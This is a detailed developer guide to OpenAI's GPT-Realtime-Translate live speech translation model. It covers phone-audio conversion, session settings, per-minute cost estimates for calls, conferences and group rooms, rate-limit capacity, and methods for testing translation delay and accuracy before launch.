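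In June, OpenAI's example waited for `session.closed` with no time limit, so a lost message could leave the program waiting indefinitely. The November version gives up after 15 seconds, a limit developers can change, and reports an error if the connection drops before the final message. It also closes the connection when it receives an error message. Developers who copied the code before the change should add these safeguards. (What to do after a dropped connection is part of running the service with real users.)

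OpenAI describes this procedure only for WebSockets, and its browser example has no closing step. A web page can at least keep the connection open for several seconds after the user presses "Stop", while the microphone sends silence, so that the rest of the translation can arrive.

The November guide also covers more programming languages, including Ruby, Go and Java. The Java examples stop after sending audio, although the Java library can receive translations and close a session. OpenAI refers Java developers to the Node.js and Python examples for the complete process.

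### Telephone calls

OpenAI's voice agents can take calls through SIP, the standard that internet phone systems use to set up calls. OpenAI tells developers to confirm that the translation model supports SIP before relying on it. In the documented setup, the developer's own server receives call audio from a phone provider and passes it to a translation session over a WebSocket.

Twilio's sample application predates GPT-Realtime-Translate but shows the general arrangement. It places a server between two phone calls, one to the customer and one to the agent. Twilio's Media Streams service copies the audio of each call to the server, which forwards it to OpenAI and plays the translation to the other person. Each direction of translation needs its own session.

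A developer who puts the new model into such a program has to add a step on the server that converts the audio. Phone networks commonly carry speech in G.711, a format with 8,000 eight-bit samples a second. OpenAI's voice-agent sessions accept G.711, so older phone code can pass the sound straight through, but over a WebSocket, translation sessions accept only 24 kHz PCM16. The table shows the conversion for 200 milliseconds of a call.

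| Stage | Samples | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G.711 from the phone network | 1,600 | 1,600 bytes |
| After decoding to 16-bit PCM | 1,600 | 3,200 bytes |
| After resampling from 8 to 24 kHz | 4,800 | 9,600 bytes |
| After base64 encoding | 4,800 | 12,800 characters |

Phone systems usually deliver sound in packets of 20 milliseconds, so the server collects ten for each message. The server reverses the process for the translated speech, decoding the base64, reducing the audio to 8 kHz, converting it to G.711 and sending it to the phone provider.

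Forgetting to resample is an easy mistake that is confusing to diagnose. The message that carries the audio has no field for the sample rate, so the service would probably read 8 kHz samples as 24 kHz, turning one second of speech into a third of a second of high-pitched sound. A developer who gets good translations from a microphone but nonsense from phone calls can check for this mistake by saving the converted audio to a file and playing it.

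Converting phone audio correctly doesn't restore the frequencies it lacks. Sound sampled 8,000 times a second can't contain frequencies above 4 kHz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies, and resampling only adds points between the existing samples. OpenAI rejects other audio formats because poorer sound "materially degrades translation quality", and converted phone audio still has poorer sound even though its format is accepted. Tests with a good headset are therefore likely to overstate how well the model will translate phone calls.

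### What developers can set

The June reference lists very few settings for a translation session:

| Setting | Possible values | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `model` | `gpt-realtime-translate` | Chooses the model when the session begins |
| `audio.output.language` | A language code, such as `en` | Sets the language of the translated speech and text |
| `audio.input.noise_reduction` | `near_field`, `far_field` or `null` | Filters the incoming sound, or turns the filter off |
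| `audio.input.transcription` | The name of a transcription model | Adds a transcript in the source language |

The `near_field` noise reduction setting is meant for headsets and other close microphones, and `far_field` is for laptops and conference rooms. A clean feed from a broadcaster's mixing desk may need no filter. Voice-agent sessions now also have a setting for noise reduction strength, from 0 to 1, but the translation reference lists only the type.

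The source transcript comes from a separate model, such as GPT-Realtime-Whisper, while GPT-Realtime-Translate works from the original audio, so the transcript and translation can disagree. If a German customer says *fünfzehn* (fifteen), the transcript may show "fünfzig" (fifty) while the translation correctly has "fifteen", or the transcript may be right and the translation wrong. The transcript helps a bilingual reviewer find the relevant moment in a call, but it doesn't show how the translation model interpreted the audio.

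Developers cannot set the source language. The model detects it automatically, according to Wiro. This is convenient for a hotel reception desk, where the next guest could speak any of dozens of languages. But if the model mistakes one language for a closely related one, the developer has no documented way to correct it.

Developers also can't choose the voice, give written instructions, supply a glossary or set the delay. OpenAI's November guide adds none of these options, so they are probably still unavailable in December 2026. GPT-Realtime-Translate sets the voice, speaking speed and delay automatically, whereas voice-agent sessions offer ten standard voices and a speaking speed from 0.25 to 1.5 times normal, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper has five delay levels.

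The lack of instructions spares developers from writing a prompt to make the model translate. King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese technology site, also considers the model less likely to treat a speaker's words as commands (*OpenAI launches GPT-Realtime-Translate, a real-time voice translation app*, 2026). That is plausible for a model that only translates, but the article doesn't report a test of it.

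The model adapts its voice to the speaker's tone, pitch and style, according to King of Computer Media. That may help an audience tell panel members apart, but it means a company can't give all its calls the same voice. To do that, the company could discard the translated audio and have a separate speech synthesiser read the transcript, which would add delay and another service to run.

### Names and technical terms without a glossary

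The lack of a glossary matters most when several translations are correct but a business uses only one. *Gleitringdichtung*, the German word for a part that stops a pump leaking around its shaft, can be translated as "mechanical seal" or "face seal". If the spare-parts catalogue uses "mechanical seal", a customer who hears "face seal" may search for the wrong thing. The model could also switch between the two terms during a call.

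If the application corrects captions with a list of replacements, it has to search the accumulated text, because a term may be split between deltas. If "face seal" arrives as " face se" and then "al", a program that checks each delta separately will miss it. A simple solution is to hold back the last few words of each caption until the next ones arrive.

This method works only for predictable mistakes. A program can always change "face seal" to "mechanical seal" on calls about pumps, but it can't recover a surname that the model has replaced with an ordinary word. For names, the developer could run GPT-Live-Transcribe on the same audio in a separate session, with the names as keywords. The application could then show the original spelling beside the translation. The source-transcript setting doesn't help because its documented options include the model's name but no keywords.

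None of these measures changes the speech. On a call without a screen, the remaining options are to have people spell or repeat important names, or to text the names afterwards.

### OpenAI's sample project

OpenAI has published three working examples for the model in the OpenAI Cookbook, its public code collection, in the folder `examples/voice_solutions/realtime_translation_guide`. They translate the audio of a browser tab, phone calls through Twilio, and video calls on LiveKit, a platform for live audio and video.

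The browser example is the easiest to try. It needs Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and an OpenAI API key. After downloading the collection, the developer opens the `browser-translation-demo` folder in a terminal and enters:

```
cp .env.example .env
npm install
npm run dev
```

The first command creates a settings file, where the developer adds the API key. The file also sets the translation model, the transcription model for source text and the local port, 5173. The second command installs the code the example depends on, and the third starts the application. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, so the audio leaves the computer.

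King of Computer Media installed this example on a Mac mini and warns that it records only the sound of a browser tab, not the microphone. Anyone who tries to translate a FaceTime call or the Zoom desktop application will see a message saying that the browser has shared no tab audio, which is easy to mistake for a fault in OpenAI's service. The user has to choose a tab and switch on audio sharing in the same window. Chrome and Edge handle this more reliably than Safari. To translate a conversation in the room, the developer can replace the tab capture with the microphone code shown earlier.

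The example's code also contains the best available list of output languages. King of Computer Media reports that it has 13 codes: Spanish (`es`), Portuguese (`pt`), French (`fr`), Japanese (`ja`), Russian (`ru`), Chinese (`zh`), German (`de`), Korean (`ko`), Hindi (`hi`), Indonesian (`id`), Vietnamese (`vi`), Italian (`it`) and English (`en`). Tamil isn't among them. This supports Wiro's list, which includes Vietnamese, over BibiGPT's, which includes Arabic.

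Each language has a single code, so a developer can't use this list to choose between Brazilian and European Portuguese, or between simplified and traditional Chinese characters. If the difference matters to customers, a native speaker should check which variety the model produces.

The examples leave out most of what a public service needs, but they are useful for finding faults. If a recording translates properly in OpenAI's browser example but badly in the developer's own application, the problem is probably in the application's audio handling. If both make the same mistake, the model is the likely cause, and the developer has few settings left to change.

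## Arranging sessions and estimating cost

A translation session takes in one audio stream and puts out one language. The number of sessions, and therefore the bill, depends on how many people speak and how many languages their listeners need. OpenAI launched the model at $0.034 a minute for each session, and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list, still showed that figure on 23 November 2026. The basic estimate is

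cost = sessions × minutes × $0.034,

or $2.04 for each hour that a session runs. OpenAI's *API Pricing* also gives a rate per second, $0.00057, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't round short calls up to a whole minute.

### One speaker and an audience

A lecture or broadcast needs one session for each output language. If an English lecture has Spanish and French listeners, the application sends the same audio to two sessions. Audience size doesn't affect the cost, as long as everyone listening in the same language shares one stream.

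For an eight-hour conference day in five languages, the estimate is

5 sessions × 480 minutes × $0.034 = $81.60.

If the programme includes 90 minutes of breaks, closing the sessions during them lowers the estimate to $66.30. Each session has an expiry time, so a full day may take several consecutive sessions per language. That shouldn't change the estimate, because OpenAI charges by duration.

OpenAI's launch example of this layout came from the video company Vimeo, which showed the model translating a product education video as it played. Customers could hear about an update in their own language without waiting for a separately produced version.

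Viewers of an online video start it at different times, so they can't share one live stream. If every viewer's player opened its own session, 10,000 viewings of a five-minute video would cost $1,700. Translating the video once and saving the result would cost $0.17 per language, and someone could check the translation before viewers heard it. OpenAI doesn't say which arrangement Vimeo used. Live translation makes sense for a live broadcast or a video that few people will watch, but a saved translation is better for a popular recording.

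### Two people on a call

A two-person call needs one session per direction. The telecoms company Deutsche Telekom was testing the model for customer support in May, so that customers could speak whichever language they found most comfortable. If the German customer and the Japanese engineer talk about the faulty pump for 30 minutes, the call costs

2 sessions × 30 minutes × $0.034 = $2.04.

The application has to keep the two voices on separate tracks. If it mixes them, the session set to Japanese also receives the engineer's Japanese, and the engineer may hear those words again a few seconds later. OpenAI warns that mixing makes it harder to tell who is speaking, label captions and handle people talking at once.

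This separation can fail if the engineer listens through a loudspeaker, because the microphone may pick up the Japanese translation and send it to be translated into German. VDO.Ninja's *Live audio translation*, a guide to using the model in a browser-based video-call tool, tells people to use headphones when testing.

### Group rooms

For group rooms, OpenAI gives a rule of thumb:

sessions ≈ active speaker tracks × distinct target languages.

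In a meeting of two German speakers, one Japanese speaker and one English speaker, translating all four tracks into all three languages takes 12 sessions and costs $24.48 an hour. Four of those sessions translate people into the language they are already speaking. Without them, each person needs only two sessions, for a total of 8 at $16.32 an hour. When everyone speaks one of the room's languages, the number of sessions needed is speakers × (languages − 1).

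To leave out those four sessions, the application needs each person's language, which it should collect when they join. But if one of the German speakers switches to English for a few minutes, the other hears it untranslated, because no session is translating that speaker into German.

Under this rule, each audio track counts as one speaker, so four panellists who share a feed count as one. Someone who only listens adds no sessions unless they need another language. Translating a four-person panel into five languages takes 20 sessions with separate tracks, at $40.80 an hour, but only 5 with a mixed feed, at $10.20. Mixing would be a mistake on a support call, but a panel organiser might reasonably accept captions without speakers' names to save that money, because panellists mostly take turns and listeners need only follow the discussion.

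Another way to save is to translate only some of the conversation. In VDO.Ninja's arrangement, one person, the host, supplies the OpenAI key and pays for everything. The tool translates between the host and the guests, but not among the guests. For example, an English-speaking host might have two guests who speak Spanish, two who speak French and one who speaks German. Translating the host takes three sessions and translating the guests takes five, so the call costs $16.32 an hour. Translating everyone for everyone would take 18 sessions and cost $36.72 an hour. The cheaper arrangement suits a host interviewing guests one at a time, but not a discussion among them.

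### In the browser or on a server

On a two-person call, each browser can open a session for the voice it receives, without a media server. OpenAI suggests the same approach for small rooms, where each listener's browser opens a session for every remote speaker the listener wants translated.

Having each browser open its own sessions duplicates work when people share a language. In the four-person meeting, each German speaker's browser opens two sessions, one for the Japanese speaker and one for the English speaker. The other two browsers open three each. That makes 10 sessions instead of 8, because both German speakers' browsers request the same two translations. The two extra sessions cost $4.08 an hour, but paying for them may be less trouble than running a server.

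The duplication grows quickly as more people join. With twelve people, four for each of three languages, every browser needs 8 sessions, so the room needs 96 sessions and costs $195.84 an hour. A server that shares the translations needs 24 sessions, at $48.96 an hour, and each participant's device no longer has to send eight streams of audio to OpenAI.

For larger rooms and production broadcasts, OpenAI recommends a program on a server. The program receives each speaker's audio once, opens one session per target language and publishes the translated tracks to the listeners. The developer then has to handle raw audio, as described under server connections, and run another service that can fail.

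VDO.Ninja's tool runs all the translation in the host's browser. Guests who want the same language share one translation of the host, and no separate server is needed, but the whole call depends on the host's computer and internet connection. VDO.Ninja advises hosts to use a dedicated API key with a spending limit. This precaution is sensible for any browser application, since a tab left open by mistake could keep a session running all night.

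### Does silence cost money?

OpenAI almost certainly charges for silence in translation sessions, though it doesn't say so outright. Its guide to voice costs says that OpenAI bills these sessions by audio duration, and developers have to send silence as part of that audio. For voice agents, the guide says the service normally filters out empty audio before charging, but it mentions no such filter for translation. For GPT-Live, OpenAI explicitly counts time when both sides are silent.

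Whether silence is billed matters most for conversations. If the two people on the 30-minute call talk for about 15 minutes each, half the audio in each session is silence. Billing only the speech would cut the cost from $2.04 to $1.02. A lecture would cost nearly the same either way, because the speaker rarely stops for long. A developer can find out by sending ten minutes of silence from an otherwise unused project and checking the charge.

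If silence costs money, sending audio only while someone is talking would reduce the bill. In the four-person meeting, an hour of people speaking one at a time contains at most 60 minutes of speech. Translating it into two languages takes 120 session minutes and costs $4.08, compared with $16.32 for continuous streams. However, the translation needs time to finish after each turn. If the speaker changes every minute and the application sends ten seconds of silence after each turn to allow for this, the cost rises to $4.76.

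That is still a saving of about 70%, but it assumes that OpenAI charges for the audio it receives. If it charges for the time a session is open, pausing the audio saves nothing, and the application would have to close the session instead. Muting the microphone in a browser doesn't help either, because the browser keeps sending silence.

Pausing also brings back the problem OpenAI warns about, in which the model runs together remarks from either side of a gap. The ten seconds of silence should reduce this, but the application may also be late to detect that someone has started talking again. If it reacts late to "Don't ship the pumps", the model may receive only "ship the pumps". The application can guard against this by always keeping the last half second of sound and sending it first when speech resumes.

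None of this is worth the effort for an occasional $2 call. A company translating thousands of hours a month could test it and have a bilingual listener check the start of each turn. Closing the sessions of someone who has been muted for half an hour is safer, although a new session takes time to connect and starts without the context of the earlier conversation.

### Transcripts and other charges

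A session includes the transcript of the translation, but the optional source transcript probably costs extra. OpenAI's cost guide says the Realtime API bills input transcription separately. That passage is about voice agents, but the source transcript in translation sessions also comes from a separate model. OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-Whisper* gives that model's price as $0.017 a minute, which would raise the cost of a session by half, to $0.051 a minute. The November price list no longer includes GPT-Realtime-Whisper, but it lists GPT-Live-Transcribe at the same price.

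At a conference with five translation sessions, the developer can turn on the source transcript in just one and pay for it once, since all five receive the same speech. Microsoft suggests using GPT-Realtime-Whisper in this way to caption events in the speaker's own language.

| Event | Translation only | Source transcript in every session | One source transcript per speaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
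| 30-minute two-way call (2 sessions) | $2.04 | $3.06 | $3.06 |
| Eight-hour day in five languages (5 sessions) | $81.60 | $122.40 | $89.76 |
| One-hour meeting of four people (8 sessions) | $16.32 | $24.48 | $20.40 |

OpenAI charges 10% more to process data in a particular region with eligible models released since 5 March 2026. The surcharge probably applies to GPT-Realtime-Translate when it runs with EU data residency. It would raise the price to $0.0374 a minute and the cost of the 30-minute call to $2.24.

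OpenAI's cost guide says OpenAI doesn't charge for Realtime API connections or bandwidth. A phone provider or video platform will still charge for its part of the call.

A voice agent told to translate has a different kind of bill, because OpenAI charges for tokens. A minute of the user's speech is 600 tokens and a minute of the model's speech is 1,200. At GPT-Realtime-2.1's prices of $32 and $64 per million audio tokens, translating one minute of speech into one minute of speech costs

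600 × $32 ÷ 1,000,000 + 1,200 × $64 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.096,

before any charges for text and earlier conversation. The small version, gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, costs $10 and $20 per million, so the same minute comes to $0.03. GPT-Realtime-Translate costs $0.068 for each minute of a two-way call, because both sessions are running. The small voice agent could therefore be the cheapest of the three for a call, if people can accept waiting for each turn to end and its translations are good enough.

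### How many sessions can run at once

OpenAI limits how many minutes of audio a customer can process each minute. The limit depends on the customer's usage tier, which rises automatically with use and spending. Free accounts can't use the model.

A live session sends one minute of audio per minute, so a limit of 50 should allow about 50 simultaneous sessions, or 25 two-way calls. This estimate is inferred from the limit's unit, because OpenAI doesn't publish a figure for simultaneous calls. The table shows the estimated capacity for each of the three layouts and the hourly cost of using the full limit.

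| Tier | Minutes of audio per minute | Two-way calls | Four-person meetings (8 sessions) | Events in five languages | Cost per hour at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 6 | 10 | $102 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 25 | 40 | $408 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 50 | 80 | $816 |
| 4 | 650 | 325 | 81 | 130 | $1,326 |
| 5 | 850 | 425 | 106 | 170 | $1,734 |

A call centre that handles 60 bilingual calls at its peak needs 120 sessions, so it would need tier 2 even if it had only a few calls for most of the day. It should also leave some room below the limit, because an application that stores speech during a dropped connection and then sends it all at once would briefly use more than one minute of audio per minute.

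The session layout affects capacity as well as cost. If a webinar opens a session in every listener's browser, a tier 1 customer exceeds the 50-session limit when the 51st listener joins. If a server shares five translations among all listeners instead, the webinar uses only five sessions, however many people are listening.

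## Testing delay and accuracy before launch

To test GPT-Realtime-Translate, a developer needs recordings of typical users, a program that logs when the translation arrives, and someone who speaks both languages. OpenAI recommends real audio and bilingual review because automatic scores miss some errors that users notice. It also advises tracking delay separately from accuracy.

The test program should send each recording at the speed of live speech:

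```python
start = time.monotonic()
for n, chunk in enumerate(chunks(recording, ms=200)):
    spoken_at = start + 0.2 * (n + 1)
    time.sleep(max(0, spoken_at - time.monotonic()))
    send(chunk)
```

`chunks` and `send` are the developer's own functions. The program sends each chunk when a live microphone would have finished recording it. Meanwhile, the receiving loop logs `time.monotonic() - start` for every delta. OpenAI derives `elapsed_ms` from the translation frames rather than from the time a delta reaches the application, so it can't replace this log.

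### The delays a listener notices

Suppose the German customer talks about the faulty pump for six seconds, and the engineer hears the translation from second 3 to second 9. The time to first translated audio is three seconds. The end delay, from the customer's last word to the end of the translation, is also three seconds. *NaturalFlow* (2026), a study of pauses in translated speech, uses similar measures called Start Offset and End Offset. It counts Start Offset from the beginning of the recording, so a second of silence before the first word adds a second to the result.

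On a call, the end delay matters most because the engineer can't sensibly answer until the translation finishes. At a lecture, the average lag during speech matters more because a listener eight seconds behind may be looking at the wrong slide.

A system can produce its first audio quickly and still deliver most of the translation late. *Better Late Than Never* (Polák, Papi and colleagues, 2025) examined entries to the IWSLT competitions and found some that produced a few words early but translated most of the sentence after the speaker had finished.

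The lag can also grow during a long talk, because a translation may take longer to say than the original. If every six-second sentence takes 6.5 seconds in the other language, a ten-minute talk of 100 sentences ends with the translation 50 seconds behind, unless the speaker pauses or the synthetic voice speeds up. To check for this, a developer can pick one sentence from each minute of a full-length recording and measure the time between the end of the original and the end of its translation.

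Text usually arrives before its audio because generating speech takes extra time. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) describes a system in which computation added about two seconds to the delay, most of it from generating the voice. OpenAI doesn't publish the gap between text and audio for its model. Developers who offer both outputs should time each one, because timing only the text would make the voice service look faster than it is.

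Even the arrival time of the audio can be misleading, because the 200-millisecond deltas play one after another. If delta *j* arrives at time *a*ⱼ, it starts playing at

*p*ⱼ = max(*a*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ₋₁ + 0.2).

For example, 20 deltas contain four seconds of speech, so if they all arrive at second 5, the listener hears the end at second 9. WebRTC doesn't deliver audio as deltas, so a developer testing in a browser can instead record the original and the translation on two channels of one file and measure the gaps in an audio editor.

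### Calculating the average lag

The usual measure of average lag is LAAL, short for length-adaptive average lagging. It compares the system with an imaginary translator that starts immediately and spreads its words evenly over the speech. Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Generation Cannot Be Rewarded*, defined it as

LAAL = (1 ÷ *τ*) × Σ (*d*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ), for *i* = 1 to *τ*,

where *d*ᵢ is the time at which translated word *i* appears and *g*ᵢ is its ideal time:

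*g*ᵢ = (*i* − 1) × *T* ÷ max(*N*, *R*).

*T* is the length of the speech, *N* is the number of words in the translation, and *R* is the number of words in a human reference translation. The sum stops at word *τ*, the first word to appear after the speech ends.

Suppose six seconds of speech produce six translated words, and the reference also has six. The ideal times are then one second apart.

| Word | Appears at | Ideal time | Lag |
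| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 s | 0 s | 3 s |
| 2 | 3.5 s | 1 s | 2.5 s |
| 3 | 4 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| 4 | 5 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| 5 | 6 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| 6 | 6.5 s | 5 s | not counted |

The fifth word appears just as the speech ends, so it is the last one counted:

LAAL = (3 + 2.5 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 2.3 seconds.

The formula uses the larger of *N* and *R* because an older version rewarded wordy translations. In a Spanish example from Papi and colleagues, a system produced *En primer lugar* ("in the first place") where the reference had only *Primero* ("first"). The extra words made every later word look early, so the older measure gave a lag of 0.198 seconds. LAAL gave 0.707 seconds, closer to the 0.846 seconds they found by matching the words by hand.

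LAAL still assumes that people speak at an even pace. If the customer stops to think for three seconds, the imaginary translator keeps producing words through the silence. *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (2026) also criticizes LAAL for counting long and short pieces of output equally. The result also depends on the unit counted. Deng and colleagues count words in English but characters in Chinese, so a developer should record which unit a test used.

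### Testing long recordings

StreamLAAL extends LAAL to long recordings. A program divides the translation into pieces that match the reference sentences, calculates LAAL for each piece and averages the results:

StreamLAAL = (LAAL₁ + LAAL₂ + … + LAALₛ) ÷ *S*,

where *S* is the number of sentences. If three sentences have lags of 2.3, 3.1 and 4.2 seconds, StreamLAAL is 3.2 seconds. The average hides the fact that the lag is rising, so it can't replace the check for drift.

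Dividing the translation correctly is difficult. Polák and colleagues tested delay measures on 594 pairs of systems translating long recordings. They determined which system in each pair was faster from the average delay between each translated word and its source word. StreamLAAL matched this result in 82% of pairs overall, but only 63% for English to Japanese. Their own measure, LongYAAL, matched it in 94% overall and 92% for Japanese. Most of the improvement came from a better tool for dividing the text, since the LAAL formula also reached 94% with that tool.

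StreamLAAL ranked two systems correctly 90% of the time only when their delays differed by a full second. A published StreamLAAL difference of 0.3 seconds is therefore not a good reason to choose one service over another. LongYAAL is the better choice for new tests, and the free OmniSTEval toolkit calculates it.

Whole recordings also give more realistic results than short clips. In clip tests, a simulator typically signals the end of the clip, and the system then immediately releases the rest of its translation. Among systems with a lag of four to five seconds, 72% of the words came after that signal. A developer might create the same problem by sending `session.close` right after each clip. Adding 15 seconds of silence after the clip is closer to a real call, where the session stays open.

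These methods use text, but a phone caller hears speech. Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, scored the spoken output of long talks in four steps:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes the translated audio, and a second program finds the time at which each word ends.
2. Another program splits the transcript into sentences and matches them by meaning to the source sentences. It can match one sentence to several, or leave a sentence unmatched.
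3. The method calculates lag and quality for each matched group.
4. It averages the results. A sentence that the system omitted or invented gets the lowest possible quality score and doesn't count towards the lag.

Without the last rule, a system could improve its score by skipping difficult sentences. If eight of ten sentences score 0.85 and the system omits the other two, the average falls to 0.68. Omissions don't make the lag worse, so a developer has to read the score and the lag together.

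Xue and colleagues used this method on English talks of about ten minutes. Two other systems drifted steadily further behind when translating into Japanese, in which sentences usually took longer to say, and the delay passed 200 seconds near the end.

*Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026) uses the start of each spoken word as its timestamp, rather than the end. Either works, but mixing the two would add a word's duration to some results.

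### Clock time and simulated delay

Some published delays include computing and network time, and others leave them out. Suppose a system needs 4 seconds of speech before it can produce a word, then spends 0.3 seconds computing and 0.2 seconds sending the result. The user gets the word at 4.5 seconds, but a simulated test that counts only the speech records it at 4 seconds.

Researchers can calculate both figures for a model they run on their own computer. *Simulstream* (2025), an open-source testing toolkit that covers only text output, reports them as StreamLAAL and StreamLAAL_CA, where CA stands for "computation-aware". Outsiders can measure only clock time for GPT-Realtime-Translate. Comparing that time with another model's simulated delay makes OpenAI's model look slower than it is.

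Koshkin and colleagues estimated how much of the delay comes from the connection and servers by measuring the time between sending the last audio and receiving the last text. The model can't be waiting for more speech at that point, so the gap is an upper limit on the connection and server delay.

Location also affects delay in clock time. Deng and colleagues ran their tests from mainland China and reached OpenAI's model through a proxy, so a developer in Frankfurt may get different delays. Developers should test from their users' region and, if possible, over the kind of connection those users will have.

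### What automatic quality scores measure

BLEU counts how many sequences of one, two, three and four words a translation shares with a reference. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of its sequences that match, then

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼.

*B* penalises short translations. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the reference length and *c* is the output length. BLEU normally adds up the counts for a whole test set, but one sentence is enough to show its weakness. Suppose the reference is "The new pump costs fifteen thousand euros including delivery".

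| Translation | Matching sequences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The new pump costs **fifty** thousand euros including delivery | 8/9, 6/8, 4/7, 2/6 | 59.7 | 11% |
| The new pump **is priced at** fifteen thousand euros including delivery | 8/11, 6/10, 4/9, 2/8 | 46.9 | 33% |

The translation with the wrong price gets the better score, because it has only one different word. A related score, chrF, compares short sequences of characters, so it gives partial credit for the right word with a different ending, but it also penalizes a wrong number too little.

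COMET is a model trained on people's ratings of translations. It compares a translation with the source text and a reference translation, so it can treat "is priced at" as equivalent to "costs". CometKiwi uses only the source and the translation, so it is useful for recorded calls that nobody has translated. Both usually give scores from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Different versions produce different scores, so a developer should record the version used and not mix results from different versions.

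The choice of score can change which system ranks first. On recorded English talks, Deng and colleagues found that their own model came first of six by COMET and CometKiwi but fifth by BLEU. They suspect that differences in wording explain the gap, but point out that COMET and CometKiwi, both trained scores, could miss the same omission.

COMET and CometKiwi also need a transcript of the source speech, and automatic transcripts contain errors. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026), a benchmark of such metrics, COMET's result for English to German fell from 32.8% with human transcripts to 27.8% with automatic ones. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) suggests using automatic transcripts only when their word error rate is below about 20%. Above that, translating the reference back into the source language gives a better source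 text.

None of these scores covers the voice. If a customer says "*we* didn't order the seal", the stress implies that somebody else did, but a transcript loses that stress. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* found that text-based scores did no better than chance on tests of meaning carried only by the voice. Scores that process the sound did no better, so checking this meaning needs a human listener.

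Transcribing speech with a recogniser to score it adds errors. When Xue and colleagues compared transcripts of one service's spoken output with the service's own text, the error rate was about 5% for Chinese, 15% for German and 27% for Japanese. A second recogniser gave similar results, so they suspected that the problem lay in the Japanese voice itself.

GPT-Realtime-Translate supplies its own transcript, so a developer can score that text and avoid errors from a separate speech recogniser. But a word garbled in the audio won't show up in the transcript. Developers can find such faults with little effort by transcribing the audio as well and listening wherever the two texts differ.

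Some testers use a language model to judge translations. In VoiceFrom's *I benchmarked OpenAI's new GPT-Realtime-Translate against four other live translation systems*, a model marked the type and severity of each error, with ten passes over every segment. The test measured delay as ear-voice span, interpreters' term for the time between hearing something and saying its translation. VoiceFrom sells a competing service, but the method is useful for deciding which recordings a person should check first.

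### Why word error rate is the wrong measure

Word error rate measures how well a system writes down what somebody said. It is

(*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript. This works for transcription because there is usually one correct text. A sentence has many correct translations, so in the pump example the right price gets an error rate of 33% and the wrong one only 11%.

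OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Prateek Sachan of BolnaAI as saying that GPT-Realtime-Translate had word error rates 12.5% lower than any other model the company tested in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. *Bolna Launches OpenAI Realtime Voice AI Models in India*, a post by Bala on BolnaAI's website, gives the same quotation but names GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the transcription model, which makes more sense for a result about word error rates. If that version is correct, the result isn't evidence about translation, or even that GPT-Realtime-Translate accepts Tamil. The Tamil-speaking clinic should first test whether it does.

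### Building a test set

OpenAI recommends preparing a "golden set" before launch if exact names or terms matter. This is a fixed collection of recordings with answers that a bilingual person has approved. For the pump manufacturer's German customers, it might include the following:

| Material | Example | What the reviewer checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names | A caller introduces herself as Jana Kowalczyk | The engineer can recognise the name |
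| Numbers | *vierundfünfzig* (54), literally "four and fifty" | The digits are in the right order |
| Phone numbers | A caller reads a number in pairs | Every digit is there |
| Dates | "The third of May, not the fifth" | The two dates keep their roles |
| Currency | "Fifteen thousand euros" | Both the amount and the currency are right |
| Specialist terms | *Gleitringdichtung* | The translation is "mechanical seal", as in the catalogue |
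| Mixed languages | A German sentence with an English product name and question | Nothing is missing or repeated |
| Accents | The price sentence from speakers in Hamburg, Vienna and Zurich | The meaning is the same each time |
| Fast speech | The price sentence at normal and high speed | The faster version is complete |
| Overlapping speech | Two colleagues talk at once on a loudspeaker | The translation doesn't combine their remarks |

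Mixed-language recordings should include switches in the middle of a phrase, which Bala found harder for voice models than switches between clauses. In one example from the post, a caller in Bengaluru reports a late order in Kannada, using the English words "order" and "delay", and then asks about its status in English.

The test set also needs a random sample of ordinary calls. A set made only of difficult sentences shows where the model fails but not how often a typical customer would have a problem. For a phone service, all the recordings should go through the same audio conversion as real calls.

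A bilingual reviewer should listen to every recording and its translation, because a transcript may not show a badly pronounced number or a change of voice. When comparing two services, the developer should not tell the reviewer which one produced each translation. A second reviewer can check a sample, and any disagreements will show where the instructions are unclear.

### A scoring sheet and a pass mark

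A simple sheet can record the harm that each error would do: 0 for none, 1 for a nuisance, 2 for lost money or a missed commitment, and 3 for danger. Here is an invented example for five German recordings:

| What the customer said, in English | What the engineer heard | Harm | End delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The new pump costs fifteen thousand euros. | The new pump costs fifty thousand euros. | 2 | 3.1 s |
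| Delivery is on the third of May. | Delivery is on the third of May. | 0 | 2.8 s |
| The mechanical seal is leaking. | The face seal is leaking. | 1 | 3.4 s |
| Don't switch the pump on. | Switch the pump on. | 3 | 2.6 s |
| I'll call back tomorrow. | (nothing) | 2 | none |

The average harm is 1.6, but several small mistakes could produce the same average as one dangerous one, so it is better to count the errors at each level of harm. The fastest translation is also the most dangerous. In *Schalten Sie die Pumpe nicht ein*, *nicht* ("not") comes near the end, so a system that starts translating too early can miss it. The missing sentence has no delay to measure, so the developer should count it as a failure instead of leaving it out.

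The pass mark for each level depends on what happens after an error. If 1,000 calls a month each mention one price and the model gets 2% of them wrong, that makes 20 wrong prices a month. This error rate may be acceptable if the company confirms every order in writing, because customers will probably notice most of the mistakes, but it isn't acceptable if staff enter the spoken price straight into a contract.

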